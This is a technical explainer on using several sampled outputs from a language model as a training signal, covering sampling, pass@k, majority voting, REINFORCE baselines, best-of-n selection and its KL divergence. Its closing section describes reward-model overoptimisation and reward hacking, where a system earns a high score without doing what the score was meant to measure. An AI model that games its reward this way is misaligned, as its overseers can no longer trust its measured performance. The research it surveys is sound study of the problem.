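# Using multiple sampled outputs from a model as a training signal in reinforcement learning

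## What several samples from one model can show

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. With a language model, the model writes an answer to a prompt, a scorer gives the answer a number, and the training software adjusts the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine what it writes. Since the model can write many different answers to the same prompt, the software can also sample several and compare them. Unlike a single answer, the comparison shows which of the model's answers score best, which answer it tends to give, and how much its answers disagree.

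Developers do this during post-training, the phase after a model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus. Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes two branches of post-training that use reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the model to give answers that people tend to like, and became widely known through ChatGPT. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards covers problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. It played a large part in training reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1, which write out long working before they answer.

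### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a raw score z for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The sampling software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole output is the product of its tokens' probabilities. So for any prompt x, the model defines a probability π(y | x) for every possible output y, though there are too many outputs to list. Researchers call this distribution the policy, and also use that word for the model being trained. One complete output is a sample, or rollout, and the samples for one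 prompt in one training step form a group.

The T in the formula is the temperature, a name that comes from the Boltzmann distribution in physics, as *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) notes. At a temperature of 1, the draw follows the probabilities the model learned. Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125 at that setting. At a temperature of 0.5 they become roughly 0.62, 0.35 and 0.04, and at 2 they become 0.42, 0.37 and 0.21. Raising the temperature makes the less likely tokens come up more often but doesn't change which tokens are more likely than others. At 0, by convention, the software always takes the most likely token (greedy decoding). Because there is a draw at every token, small differences early in an output can grow. Two programs written for the same prompt may differ in the name of a variable or, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out,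 in the whole algorithm.

Greedy decoding should produce the same output every time, but on real servers it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports 80 different texts among 1,000 answers generated at temperature 0 to a request for information about the physicist Richard Feynman. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". They diverged because the number of requests the server processed together varied, which changed the order in which the hardware added rounded numbers. With software that fixed the order, all 1,000 answers were identical. This is a minor source of variety compared with deliberate sampling, but it means that the probabilities themselves shift slightly from run to run.

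### Eight answers to one question

Take a mathematics question whose correct answer is 36, and suppose that eight samples come back as follows. The numbers are invented.

| Sample | Final answer | Reward-model score | Verifier | In the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 42 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 42 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 42 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 36 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 36 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
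| 7 | 36 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 12 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

Each of the last three columns could serve as the reward, the number that training tries to raise on average. A reward model is a learned scorer, usually a language model, that predicts which outputs people or another judge would prefer. A verifier is a program or reference answer used to check whether an output is correct. Here the check compares the final answer with the gold label, 36, and for code it might run a set of tests. The last column marks the samples that share the majority answer, the most common one in the group, so it needs no outside information.

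The scorers disagree. Sample 1 has the highest reward-model score, samples 5 to 7 pass the verifier, and a vote returns 42.

How good is the model on this question, then? That depends on how many attempts count. Pass@1 is the probability that a single sample is correct, and pass@k the probability that at least one of k samples is. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex, estimate it by drawing n samples, with n at least as large as k, counting the c correct ones and computing

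$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

and then averaging over problems. The ratio is the chance that k samples picked from the n are all wrong. With three correct out of eight, the estimate is 0.375 for pass@1, 0.64 for pass@2, 0.93 for pass@4 and 1 for pass@8. The tempting shortcut 1 − (1 − 0.375)^k gives only 0.85 at k = 4, and Chen and colleagues show that it is biased.

Maj@k is the accuracy of the majority answer over k samples. For these eight samples, it is zero. If the policy's true probabilities matched the shares in the table, pass@k would approach 1 with more samples, but maj@k would approach 0 because 42 would be increasingly likely to win the vote. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) makes the more general theoretical point that additional samples don't guarantee steady improvement in majority voting, because the vote depends on the model's own distribution.

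Real models can also produce correct samples that selection methods fail to find. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports that a DeepSeek coding model solved 15.9% of the software problems in the SWE-bench Lite benchmark with one sample and 56% with 250, when automatic tests could identify the correct samples. In domains without such tests, majority voting and reward models stopped improving beyond several hundred samples. The best temperature also depends on the measure. For one small Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, where variety helps because only one sample has to work.

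### Two meanings of "preference"

The literature uses "preference" in two senses that are easy to confuse. In the first, an output is preferred when an outside scorer (a person, a reward model, or a verifier) ranks it above another. In the second, a model "prefers" an answer when it produces that answer more often or gives it a higher probability. Only the first sense concerns the quality of an output by somebody's standard, since the second describes the policy's behavior regardless of whether its answers are any good.

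A model can generate a correct answer without assigning it the highest probability. Chen and colleagues drew 100 programs per problem from a version of Codex further trained on correct functions. A single sample solved 37.7% of the problems. Choosing the sample with the highest average log-probability per token solved 44.5%, and choosing one that passed the tests solved 77.5%. Selecting by average log-probability was therefore better than choosing at random, but it missed most of the available gain. Selecting by summed log-probability could be slightly worse than random.

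In the running example, the vote and the reward model both favor 42, but for unrelated reasons. It wins the vote because four samples reached it, and it ranks first under the reward model because one of them, sample 1, scored high. Without sample 1, the vote would be tied at three each, and the top score would belong to sample 5, which is correct.

This is not a bad reward model. When each of the three correct samples is paired with each of the five wrong ones, it ranks the correct sample higher in 10 of the 15 pairs. Its average score is 0.63 for 36 and 0.575 for 42. But it gives its highest score to a wrong sample, and this mistake matters most because anyone who keeps only the best-scoring sample will keep that one.

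The best of the eight samples scores 0.9, and the average is 0.5375, which is also the expected score of one sample picked at random. A user who draws eight samples and keeps the best therefore gains 0.3625 over the expected score of a single sample. This gap also suggests what training might achieve, since the policy can already produce a 0.9 output and would only have to do so more often. If all eight scores were equal, choosing among them would gain nothing.

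But the gap is measured in reward-model score. According to the verifier, 37.5% of the samples in this group are correct, and the one with the highest score is wrong. Picking that sample instead of a random one raises the expected score by 0.3625 and lowers the expected accuracy to zero. A single invented question can't show how often this happens, but it does show that score and accuracy can move in opposite directions. A large gap between the best and average scores should therefore count as an opportunity only to the extent that the scorer is reliable.

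### Agreement as a sign of confidence

If all eight samples gave 36, the model would seem more certain than if they split four, three and one. Research gives reasonable support for reading the spread this way. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) group sampled outputs by meaning and take the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. A model is calibrated in this sense if, for example, its most common answer is right on 70% of the questions where its confidence is 70%. They found that base models, which have only learned to predict text, are remarkably close to calibrated on question-answering tasks, although nobody trained them to be.

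Their proposed explanation is that a model with 70% confidence and 60% accuracy could improve its predictions just by shifting some probability away from its leading answer, and pretraining should already have made most improvements this easy. The argument requires the model to be able to predict its own spread of answers before it starts writing. A model that reasons step by step may be unable to do this, because its answer may depend on reasoning it has not yet written. Nakkiran and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning did break calibration, as did instruction tuning with reinforcement learning. Most models that developers train with groups of samples have one or both of these features, so the 50% share for 42 can't be taken as a 50% chance that 42 is right.

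Eight draws are also too few to estimate the probabilities precisely. If the true probability of 42 were one half, its share in a group of eight would typically be off by about 18 percentage points, so a lead of four to three could easily be due to chance.

Drawing more samples removes the noise but not the harder problem that a model can be consistently wrong. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate course had drawn from OpenAI's gpt-4.1 family, 50 per question. Higher agreement was associated with a correct majority answer in all twelve conditions, but only weakly, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. On GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, gpt-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller gpt-4.1-mini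 was less consistent but slightly more accurate. The exact figures are uncertain because participants wrote their own prompts and did not log model versions. In a small rerun with fixed versions, gpt-4.1 was again more consistent than gpt-4.1-mini, but the two were equally accurate.

Using a larger model does not clearly solve this problem. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted the questions on which a model's greedy answer was wrong and fifteen further samples all repeated it. As Qwen and Llama models increased in size, these errors stayed about as frequent or rose slightly, while other errors became much rarer. Semantic entropy, which measures how widely samples spread over different meanings, detected the other errors well but did roughly no better than chance on the unanimous ones, because those samples did not differ in meaning.

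*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) has the cleanest comparison, because it runs the same Qwen3 weights with reasoning on and off, taking eight samples per problem. Its central measure is the probability that two wrong samples for the same problem give the same answer. In the running example, four of the five wrong samples say 42, so the figure is (4 × 3)/(5 × 4) = 0.6. Turning reasoning on raised the average in all ten comparisons, for instance from 0.379 to 0.509 for the 8-billion-parameter model on the MATH-500 problem set. Several of the individual differences are statistically uncertain, so the evidence is their consistent direction, which held in all nine comparisons restricted to problems where both modes made at least two errors. Reasoning also made errors rarer. The share of problems with at most three correct samples out of eight,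 as in the running example, fell on average from 36.9% to 13.6%. Voting among a reasoning model's samples therefore involves fewer hard cases, but in those that remain, the wrong answers are more likely to match.

### Sample, score, compare, update

Nearly all the training methods that use several samples follow the same loop. For each prompt, the software draws a group of samples from the policy, and a scorer assigns each sample a reward. The software then compares the rewards to determine which samples are better, and updates the weights to make those samples more likely and, in many methods, the worse ones less likely. Lambert points out that this is simpler than the usual reinforcement learning setting, where each action changes the situation for the next, because a whole output normally counts as one action with one reward.

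Many methods restrain the update as well, so that the policy does not drift far from a reference model π_ref, typically the model as it was before this stage of training. They measure the drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. If training moved the shares of the answers 42, 36 and 12 from 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125 to 0.25, 0.625 and 0.125, the divergence would be about 0.15. The training objective is the average reward minus β times the divergence. A larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point.

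The methods differ first in how they score samples. Suppose a sample's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, which serves as a baseline. The update reinforces samples with a positive advantage and penalises those with a negative one. Sample 1 has an advantage of +0.3625 under the reward model, −0.375 under the verifier and +0.5 if the reward is membership of the majority. Sample 5, which is correct, has advantages of +0.2625, +0.625 and −0.5, in the same order. The same eight samples can therefore train the model towards the right answer or away from it, depending on how they are scored.

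Another choice is whether to train on only the winner, a winner and a loser, or the whole group. The samples may come from the current policy or an earlier version of it. Even with the current policy, the software that generates text and the software that trains on it may compute different probabilities for the same output, so the samples can effectively come from a slightly different policy. In an experiment by Thinking Machines, the reward collapsed partway through training unless the company corrected for that mismatch or removed it.

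The last choice is what to compare each sample with. Sample 3 has a reward-model score of 0.5, so training would reinforce it if the baseline were zero but make it slightly less likely if the baseline were the group average of 0.5375. In a pairwise comparison, the result depends on the other sample, since sample 3 beats sample 4 and loses to sample 5.

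## Extra samples as a baseline, 1992 to 2019

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the mathematics of choosing what to compare a sample with in small neural networks with random outputs. The same mathematics applies to a model that writes text.

Training needs the gradient of the average reward, which is the direction in which to change the weights θ so that the average reward rises fastest. For one prompt x, the average reward is

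$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(y)$$

Nobody can compute this sum, because there are too many possible outputs. But only the probabilities depend on the weights, and the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. So

$$\nabla J = \sum_y r(y)\,\nabla \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

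The last expression is an average over outputs drawn from the policy, so sampling can estimate it. The software draws an output, finds the change in weights that would make that output more likely, and multiplies the change by the reward. It doesn't have to differentiate the reward, so a verifier that returns only 0 or 1 is enough.

Williams named this family of algorithms REINFORCE, an acronym for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". The factor is the learning rate, the offset reinforcement is the reward minus a baseline b, and the eligibility is the gradient of the output's log-probability. That log-probability is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities, so every token's gradient gets the same multiplier, whether or not the token affected the result. Williams observed that spreading credit and blame uniformly over time made learning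 especially slow.

### Why the baseline matters

Subtracting b changes the estimate by b times the gradient of the log-probability. On average this change is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big] = b \sum_y \nabla \pi(y \mid x) = b\,\nabla \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

Probabilities sum to one, so a bonus that every output receives can't make all of them more likely. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the true gradient, whatever the value of b. The proof requires that b not depend on the sampled output, but b may depend on the prompt, the current weights or earlier rewards.

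A single estimate can still be far from the average, and the baseline affects how far. Suppose a policy has one weight, w, which sets the probability p of answering 36, and that p is 0.375, as in the running example. If p is the logistic function of w (a case Williams also treats), the gradient of the log-probability is 1 − p = 0.625 for a sample that answers 36 and −p = −0.375 for any other sample. Increasing w makes 36 more likely.

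| Reward if correct / wrong | Baseline | Push from a correct sample | Push from a wrong sample | Average push | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | 0 | +0.625 | 0 | 0.234 | 0.303 |
| 1 / 0 | 0.375 | +0.391 | +0.141 | 0.234 | 0.121 |
| 11 / 10 | 0 | +6.875 | −3.75 | 0.234 | 5.14 |

The last row adds 10 to every reward, which doesn't change which answer is better or the average push. But five samples in eight now push the weight the wrong way, each 16 times as hard as the average push. Williams describes the same problem: if rewards are always positive and the baseline is zero, the weight follows a biased random walk and may settle on the worse output. With two outputs, any baseline between the two rewards prevents this because every sample then pushes the weight the right way.

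Williams points out that using the average reward as the baseline doesn't minimise the noise. In the one-weight policy the ideal baseline is 0.625, at which both kinds of sample move the weight by the same amount, 0.234. The rarer output has a larger effect on the weight each time it is sampled, so its reward counts for more in the ideal baseline than in the average. The ideal baseline is harder to estimate, however, and using it gave only a slight gain in the simulations Williams cites.

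Early researchers used a running average of past rewards as the baseline. This works badly when prompts vary in difficulty. If a model gets half of its training questions right overall, a baseline of 0.5 is too low for the easy questions and too high for the hard ones. The baseline should therefore be specific to the prompt. To get such a baseline, researchers can either train a second network, called a critic or value model, to predict the reward, or run the policy again on the same prompt.

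### The greedy output as the baseline

In *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016) at IBM ran the policy a second time to get a baseline. Their models wrote one-sentence descriptions of photographs. Such models learned by predicting the next word of human-written captions, but researchers judged them by automatic scores such as CIDEr, which compares a finished caption with several human ones. CIDEr isn't differentiable, so optimizing it directly required reinforcement learning.

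For each image, self-critical training generates two captions. One is a random sample, and the other is the greedy caption, which the model would produce when in use. The advantage of the sample is its own score minus the greedy caption's score:

$$A = r(y_{sample}) - r(y_{greedy})$$

Training raises the probability of samples that score higher than the greedy caption and lowers the probability of those that score lower. The greedy caption doesn't depend on the random draw, so using its score as the baseline keeps the gradient estimate unbiased, and the method doesn't need a critic.

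The best-known result was a CIDEr score of 114.7 on the official server of the MSCOCO captioning benchmark, against a previous best of 104.9. It came from an ensemble of four models with a newer architecture, so it is weak evidence about the baseline's effect. Better evidence comes from a comparison over four random seeds, using a type of model whose best score before reinforcement learning was 97.9. REINFORCE averaged 110.4 without a baseline, 113.2 with a learned baseline and 113.8 with the greedy baseline. Most of the gain therefore came from training on CIDEr, which helped even without a baseline. Adding a baseline gained about three more points, and the greedy one was only slightly better than the learned one, a difference significant at the 10% level.

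In the same experiments, beam search (which keeps several partial captions going at once and returns the most probable) added 3.1 points for the simplest model before the training but nothing afterwards, because training had made the greedy caption about as good as what the search could find. The results also depended heavily on which score was used for training. Training on METEOR, another measure of caption quality, raised METEOR from 24.1 to 25.9 but lowered CIDEr from 90.9 to 80.5.

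During the first pass through the data, most randomly sampled captions scored well below the greedy baseline, so nearly every sample received a penalty and the gradient was much noisier than with a learned baseline. After that it was generally less noisy. *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* (2020) later reduced the noise in captioning by changing only the baseline.

*ReMax* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to language models, with a reward model in place of CIDEr. The usual algorithm for RLHF at the time, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trained a value model of about the same size as the policy. For a policy with 7 billion parameters, the value model and the data structures used to train it took up 46% of the GPU memory. ReMax drops the value model and subtracts the score of the greedy answer instead, which made training about 1.6 times as fast in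 the paper's measurements. Plain REINFORCE also avoids the value model, but it was not a usable alternative because its gradients were very noisy and its reward was poor on a model with 1.3 billion parameters.

Li and colleagues argue that a value model is worth using when the environment is random or when trying an action is slow. Neither condition holds for short chat answers, because adding a token to a text has only one possible result and a small model finishes an answer within about ten seconds. The speed argument is weaker for reasoning models, which may generate text for much longer.

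### The other samples as the baseline

Generating the greedy output takes as much computation as generating a training sample, but the software uses it only as a baseline. *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2019) avoids this extra generation by drawing several random samples per prompt and using each one both for training and in the baseline for the others. A follow-up paper, *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Random Variables by Sampling without Replacement* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2020), traces the idea to 2016 work by Andriy Mnih and Danilo Rezende.

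With G samples, the baseline for sample i is the average reward of the other G − 1, and the gradient estimate averages over the group:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \nabla \log \pi(y_i \mid x)\left(r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j\right)$$

Why leave out the sample's own reward? The proof above required a baseline that doesn't depend on the sampled output. Two different samples are independent draws, so for j ≠ i the average of a product is the product of the averages:

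$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_j\,\nabla \log \pi(y_i \mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}[r_j]\cdot\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi(y_i \mid x)\big] = 0$$

Every term in the baseline therefore vanishes on average. For j = i this fails, because the reward and the gradient belong to the same output, and the average of their product is the very gradient that training wants to follow. A baseline equal to the plain group average contains a share 1/G of the sample's own reward, so it subtracts a share 1/G of the true gradient:

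$$\nabla J - \frac{1}{G}\nabla J = \frac{G-1}{G}\,\nabla J$$

This bias is milder than the word suggests. The estimate still points in the right direction on average and is merely too short, by one eighth for a group of eight and by half for a pair. The correction is a constant factor. Writing r̄ for the average of the whole group, the other rewards add up to Gr̄ − r_i, and so

$$r_i - \frac{G\bar{r} - r_i}{G-1} = \frac{G}{G-1}\,(r_i - \bar{r})$$

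Leave-one-out is the same as subtracting the group average and multiplying by G/(G − 1). If every group has the same size G, this factor has the same effect as a slightly higher learning rate. The two methods differ in effect when group sizes vary, or when a method modifies the advantages further.

The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) compares this baseline to a value function that has no parameters and is re-estimated at each training step. The baseline is a noisy substitute when G is small, but it still greatly reduced the gradient's variance in the follow-up experiments. On a model that compresses images of handwritten digits into discrete codes, with four samples, the logarithm of the variance was 13.81 for REINFORCE without a baseline, 8.48 with a baseline from separately drawn samples and 7.06 with leave-one-out. If the logarithm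 is natural, leave-one-out cut the variance by a factor of more than 800 compared with using no baseline.

Kool and his co-authors were more interested in drawing samples without replacement, so that no output comes up twice. The samples are then no longer independent, so the formula needs correction weights to remain unbiased. They tested this on the travelling salesman problem, where a model is given 20 locations and must output a short route through all of them. With the same total number of samples, sampling without replacement beat both ordinary leave-one-out and a greedy baseline. But in the experiment on digits, its advantage almost disappeared when there were very many possible outputs (7.05 against 7.06), because ordinary sampling then rarely produces duplicates. They concluded that ordinary leave-one-out is simple, strong and often preferable.

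Language models are nearly always in that situation. In the running example, four of the eight samples end in 42, but their full texts would normally differ. Researchers adopted ordinary leave-one-out for RLHF in 2024, and GRPO, which appeared the same year, also starts by comparing each sample with its group.

### Two baselines on the eight answers

If the verifier scores the samples, the three that answer 36 get a reward of 1 and the other five get 0. For a correct sample, two of the other seven are correct, so its advantage is 1 − 2/7 = 0.714. For a wrong sample, three of the other seven are correct, so its advantage is 0 − 3/7 = −0.429. Both are 8/7 times the advantages measured against the group average, which are 0.625 and −0.375.

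For the greedy baseline, suppose the greedy answer is 42, which is wrong and earns 0. The last column shows what would change if the greedy answer were 36.

| | Leave-one-out | Greedy answer 42 | Greedy answer 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 3 correct samples | +0.714 | +1 | 0 |
| Each of the 5 wrong samples | −0.429 | 0 | −1 |
| Standard deviation of the push on w, groups of eight | 0.062 | 0.107 | 0.064 |

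Leave-one-out reinforces the correct samples and penalises the wrong ones in the same update. A greedy baseline does only one of these, depending on whether the greedy answer is correct. If the greedy answer is 42, which is wrong, the wrong samples have no direct effect. The update imitates the correct samples, much as expert iteration does, and 42 loses probability only because 36 gains it. If the greedy answer is 36, the update only penalises the wrong samples.

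All three have the same average push, 0.234 in the one-weight policy, so they have the same effect over enough groups, but some are noisier than others. When the greedy answer is 42, the greedy baseline would need about three times as many samples to match the precision of leave-one-out. When it is 36, the two are nearly equally precise. These figures hold only for a policy with a single weight. In both cases, the greedy baseline also needs a ninth output.

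## Choosing the best of n by a learned score, from 2020

Best-of-n sampling uses extra samples to choose an output, whereas a baseline uses them to make each training update less noisy. It draws n samples from the model for a prompt, scores them with a reward model, and returns the one with the highest score. The model's weights stay the same, so the method requires no reinforcement learning, but generating each answer takes n times as much compute.

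### A test tool that became a rival to training

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained OpenAI models to summarise Reddit posts. They collected about 65,000 human comparisons between pairs of summaries, and trained a reward model r so that the difference between two scores predicts which summary a person will choose:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y_1) - r(y_2))}}$$

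A sample that leads another by one point has a 73% chance of winning the comparison. In the running example, sample 1 leads sample 5 by 0.1, which on this scale would give it only a 52.5% chance. Choosing the sample with the highest score ignores how narrow the lead is.

Stiennon and colleagues trained their main models with PPO. They used best-of-n to test scoring methods, because best-of-n works with any score and needs no tuning. They drew up to 2,048 summaries per post from a model with 1.3 billion parameters. When they selected summaries by ROUGE, an automatic measure of overlap with a human-written summary, quality peaked with fewer samples and at a much lower level than when they selected by the reward models. At the same average reward, people judged the best-of-n and PPO summaries to be of similar quality, although PPO had moved further from the original model in KL divergence. Training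 their larger model with reinforcement learning took about 320 GPU-days.

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, applied the method to GSM8K, their new set of 8,500 grade-school math problems. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on the training problems, sampled 100 solutions to each, and labelled each solution by whether its final answer was right. They then trained a second model to predict the label. This model, which they called a verifier, is a reward model, because it scores solutions without access to the correct answer at test time. Keeping the highest-scoring of 100 solutions to each test problem helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger, though it didn't help when the training set was small.

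The generator had only two passes through the training data. With more passes, its single-answer accuracy kept rising, but the share of problems that at least one of 100 samples solved fell sharply because the samples became less varied. A large generator with a small scorer did much better than a small generator with a large scorer. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that the scorer may often rely on fairly coarse cues. The 6-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose up to 400 samples per problem and then declined. They attribute the decline to the growing risk of finding a wrong solution that the scorer rates highly.

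*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) compared best-of-n directly with reinforcement learning. Its models searched the web through a text-based browser and wrote long answers with references. The models first learned to imitate about 6,000 human demonstrations, and a reward model then learned from about 16,000 comparisons. In tests of the 175-billion-parameter models, people preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the imitation model 68% of the time. They preferred the model trained with PPO, a reinforcement learning method, to the imitation model 58% of the time. Combining the two methods added little to best-of-n alone. People preferred the best-of-64 answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time.

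Best-of-64 used more compute per question in this comparison, since it browsed and answered 64 times. Nakano and colleagues suggest that the extra attempts may have helped by letting the system visit many more websites and then judge what it had found. Their reward model was also trained mostly on outputs from the imitation model and best-of-n, which may have made it less reliable on PPO's outputs.

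### The distribution of the winner

Best-of-n is simple enough to analyse exactly. Replace each output's score with its quantile u, the share of the policy's outputs that score lower. If no two outputs have the same score, the quantile of a random sample is uniform between 0 and 1. The highest of n quantiles is below u only if all n are, which has probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives the density nuⁿ⁻¹, and so the winner's distribution is

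$$\pi_n(y \mid x) = n\,u(y)^{n-1}\,\pi(y \mid x)$$

Choosing the best of n = 8 outputs makes the highest-scoring outputs nearly eight times as likely as before, and makes an output in the middle of the ranking one sixteenth as likely. No output can become more than n times as likely, whereas reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit.

The chance that the winner beats one fresh sample from the policy is the winner's average quantile:

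$$\int_0^1 u \cdot n u^{n-1}\,du = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

The same result follows from symmetry. Each of the n + 1 samples is equally likely to have the highest score, so the fresh one comes first with probability 1/(n + 1). The KL divergence from the original policy is the average logarithm of the factor nuⁿ⁻¹:

$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du = \log n + (n-1)\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log u\,du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

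because the last integral equals −1/n. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

| n | Chance of beating one fresh sample | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2/3 = 0.667 | 0.19 |
| 8 | 8/9 = 0.889 | 1.20 |
| 64 | 64/65 = 0.985 | 3.17 |
| 1,000 | 1000/1001 = 0.999 | 5.91 |

Neither quantity depends on the prompt, the policy or the reward model. The win rate is high because the same reward model selects the answer and scores the comparison. By the reward model's scores, the best of 64 WebGPT answers should beat a single answer 98.5% of the time, but people preferred it only 68% of the time. The gap comes from both errors in the reward model and noise in human judgements.

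### Why the KL formula is an upper bound

For years, researchers treated the formula log n − (n − 1)/n as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound on the divergence from the original model. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most raise the better output's probability from 1/2 to 1, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

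The derivation above treats every quantile as a different output. But an output with probability p covers a range of quantiles of width p, and selection favours the upper end of that range. The formula counts this as a change in the distribution, although the text is the same across the range. Merging these quantiles into one output can only reduce the divergence. Ties in the score have the same effect.

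In the running example, suppose the verifier picks the winner and breaks ties at random. If 37.5% of the policy's outputs are correct, the best of eight is correct with probability 1 − 0.625⁸ = 0.977. The KL divergence is 0.86 nats instead of 1.20, and it can't exceed log(1/0.375) = 0.98 for any number of samples. The winner strictly beats a fresh sample 61% of the time and ties with it 38% of the time, so the win probability of 8/9 no longer holds either.

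For long texts scored by a reward model, the formula's error is usually negligible. Beirami and colleagues show that if no output has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 8 and δ = 0.0001, that is about 0.01 nats. The formula is less reliable for short answers, at low temperatures, or when n is large enough that outputs repeat. For those cases, Beirami and colleagues propose an estimate that uses the probability of the selected output.

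### Best-of-n is close to the best possible trade

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, asked which policy has the highest win rate against the original model for a given KL divergence. They considered policies that multiply each output's original probability by a factor that never decreases as its score rises. This class includes best-of-n and the policy that RLHF aims for, which uses a factor proportional to exp(r/β).

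Since the win rate is the average quantile, maximizing it at a given divergence is the usual RLHF objective with the quantile u in place of the score. The optimal policy therefore multiplies the original model's probabilities by a factor proportional to exp(cu), where the constant c sets the divergence. The factor for best-of-n is proportional to uⁿ⁻¹, but the two curves are so similar that its win rate is never more than one percentage point below the optimum, and the gap is largest at n = 2. At the same divergence as best-of-8, the highest possible win rate is 88.97%, and best-of-8 achieves 88.89%.

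The theorem assumes that scores are continuous, with no ties, and that the reward used for selection also determines the winner, so it doesn't cover a reward model that disagrees with people. It also concerns how often the winner is better, not by how much, and a policy that maximises the average score would use a different factor. KL divergence is a rough measure of unwanted change. In their experiments, Gui and colleagues found large differences in answer length that the estimated divergence did not reflect.

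Within these limits, the result explains why best-of-n competes so well with reinforcement learning. Its main disadvantage is that it requires drawing n samples for every answer. Developers can avoid this by training a model to imitate the highest-scoring samples, or by training it on pairs of best and worst samples.

### When the score is wrong

In the running example, sample 1 has the highest score but is wrong. Suppose the policy can produce only these eight outputs, each with probability 1/8, and we draw new groups of different sizes from it. The formula for the winner's distribution gives the following results.

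| n | Average reward-model score of the winner | Chance that the winner is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 37.5% |
| 2 | 0.68 | 45.3% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 46.3% |
| 4 | 0.79 | 44.9% |
| 8 | 0.85 | 32.1% |
| 16 | 0.89 | 11.8% |

The score keeps rising, but accuracy peaks at n = 3 and then falls towards zero. With small groups, selection mostly rejects samples near the bottom of the ranking, where the reward model is right that they are bad. With large groups, sample 1 is almost always present, so its overrated score decides the result. (A fresh group of eight contains it only 66% of the time, so accuracy at n = 8 isn't yet zero.)

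Researchers call this pattern overoptimisation, and use the term reward hacking when a system gets a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured overoptimisation systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

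The gold score first rose and then fell, both with best-of-n and with PPO. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, they fitted these curves to the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{RL}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

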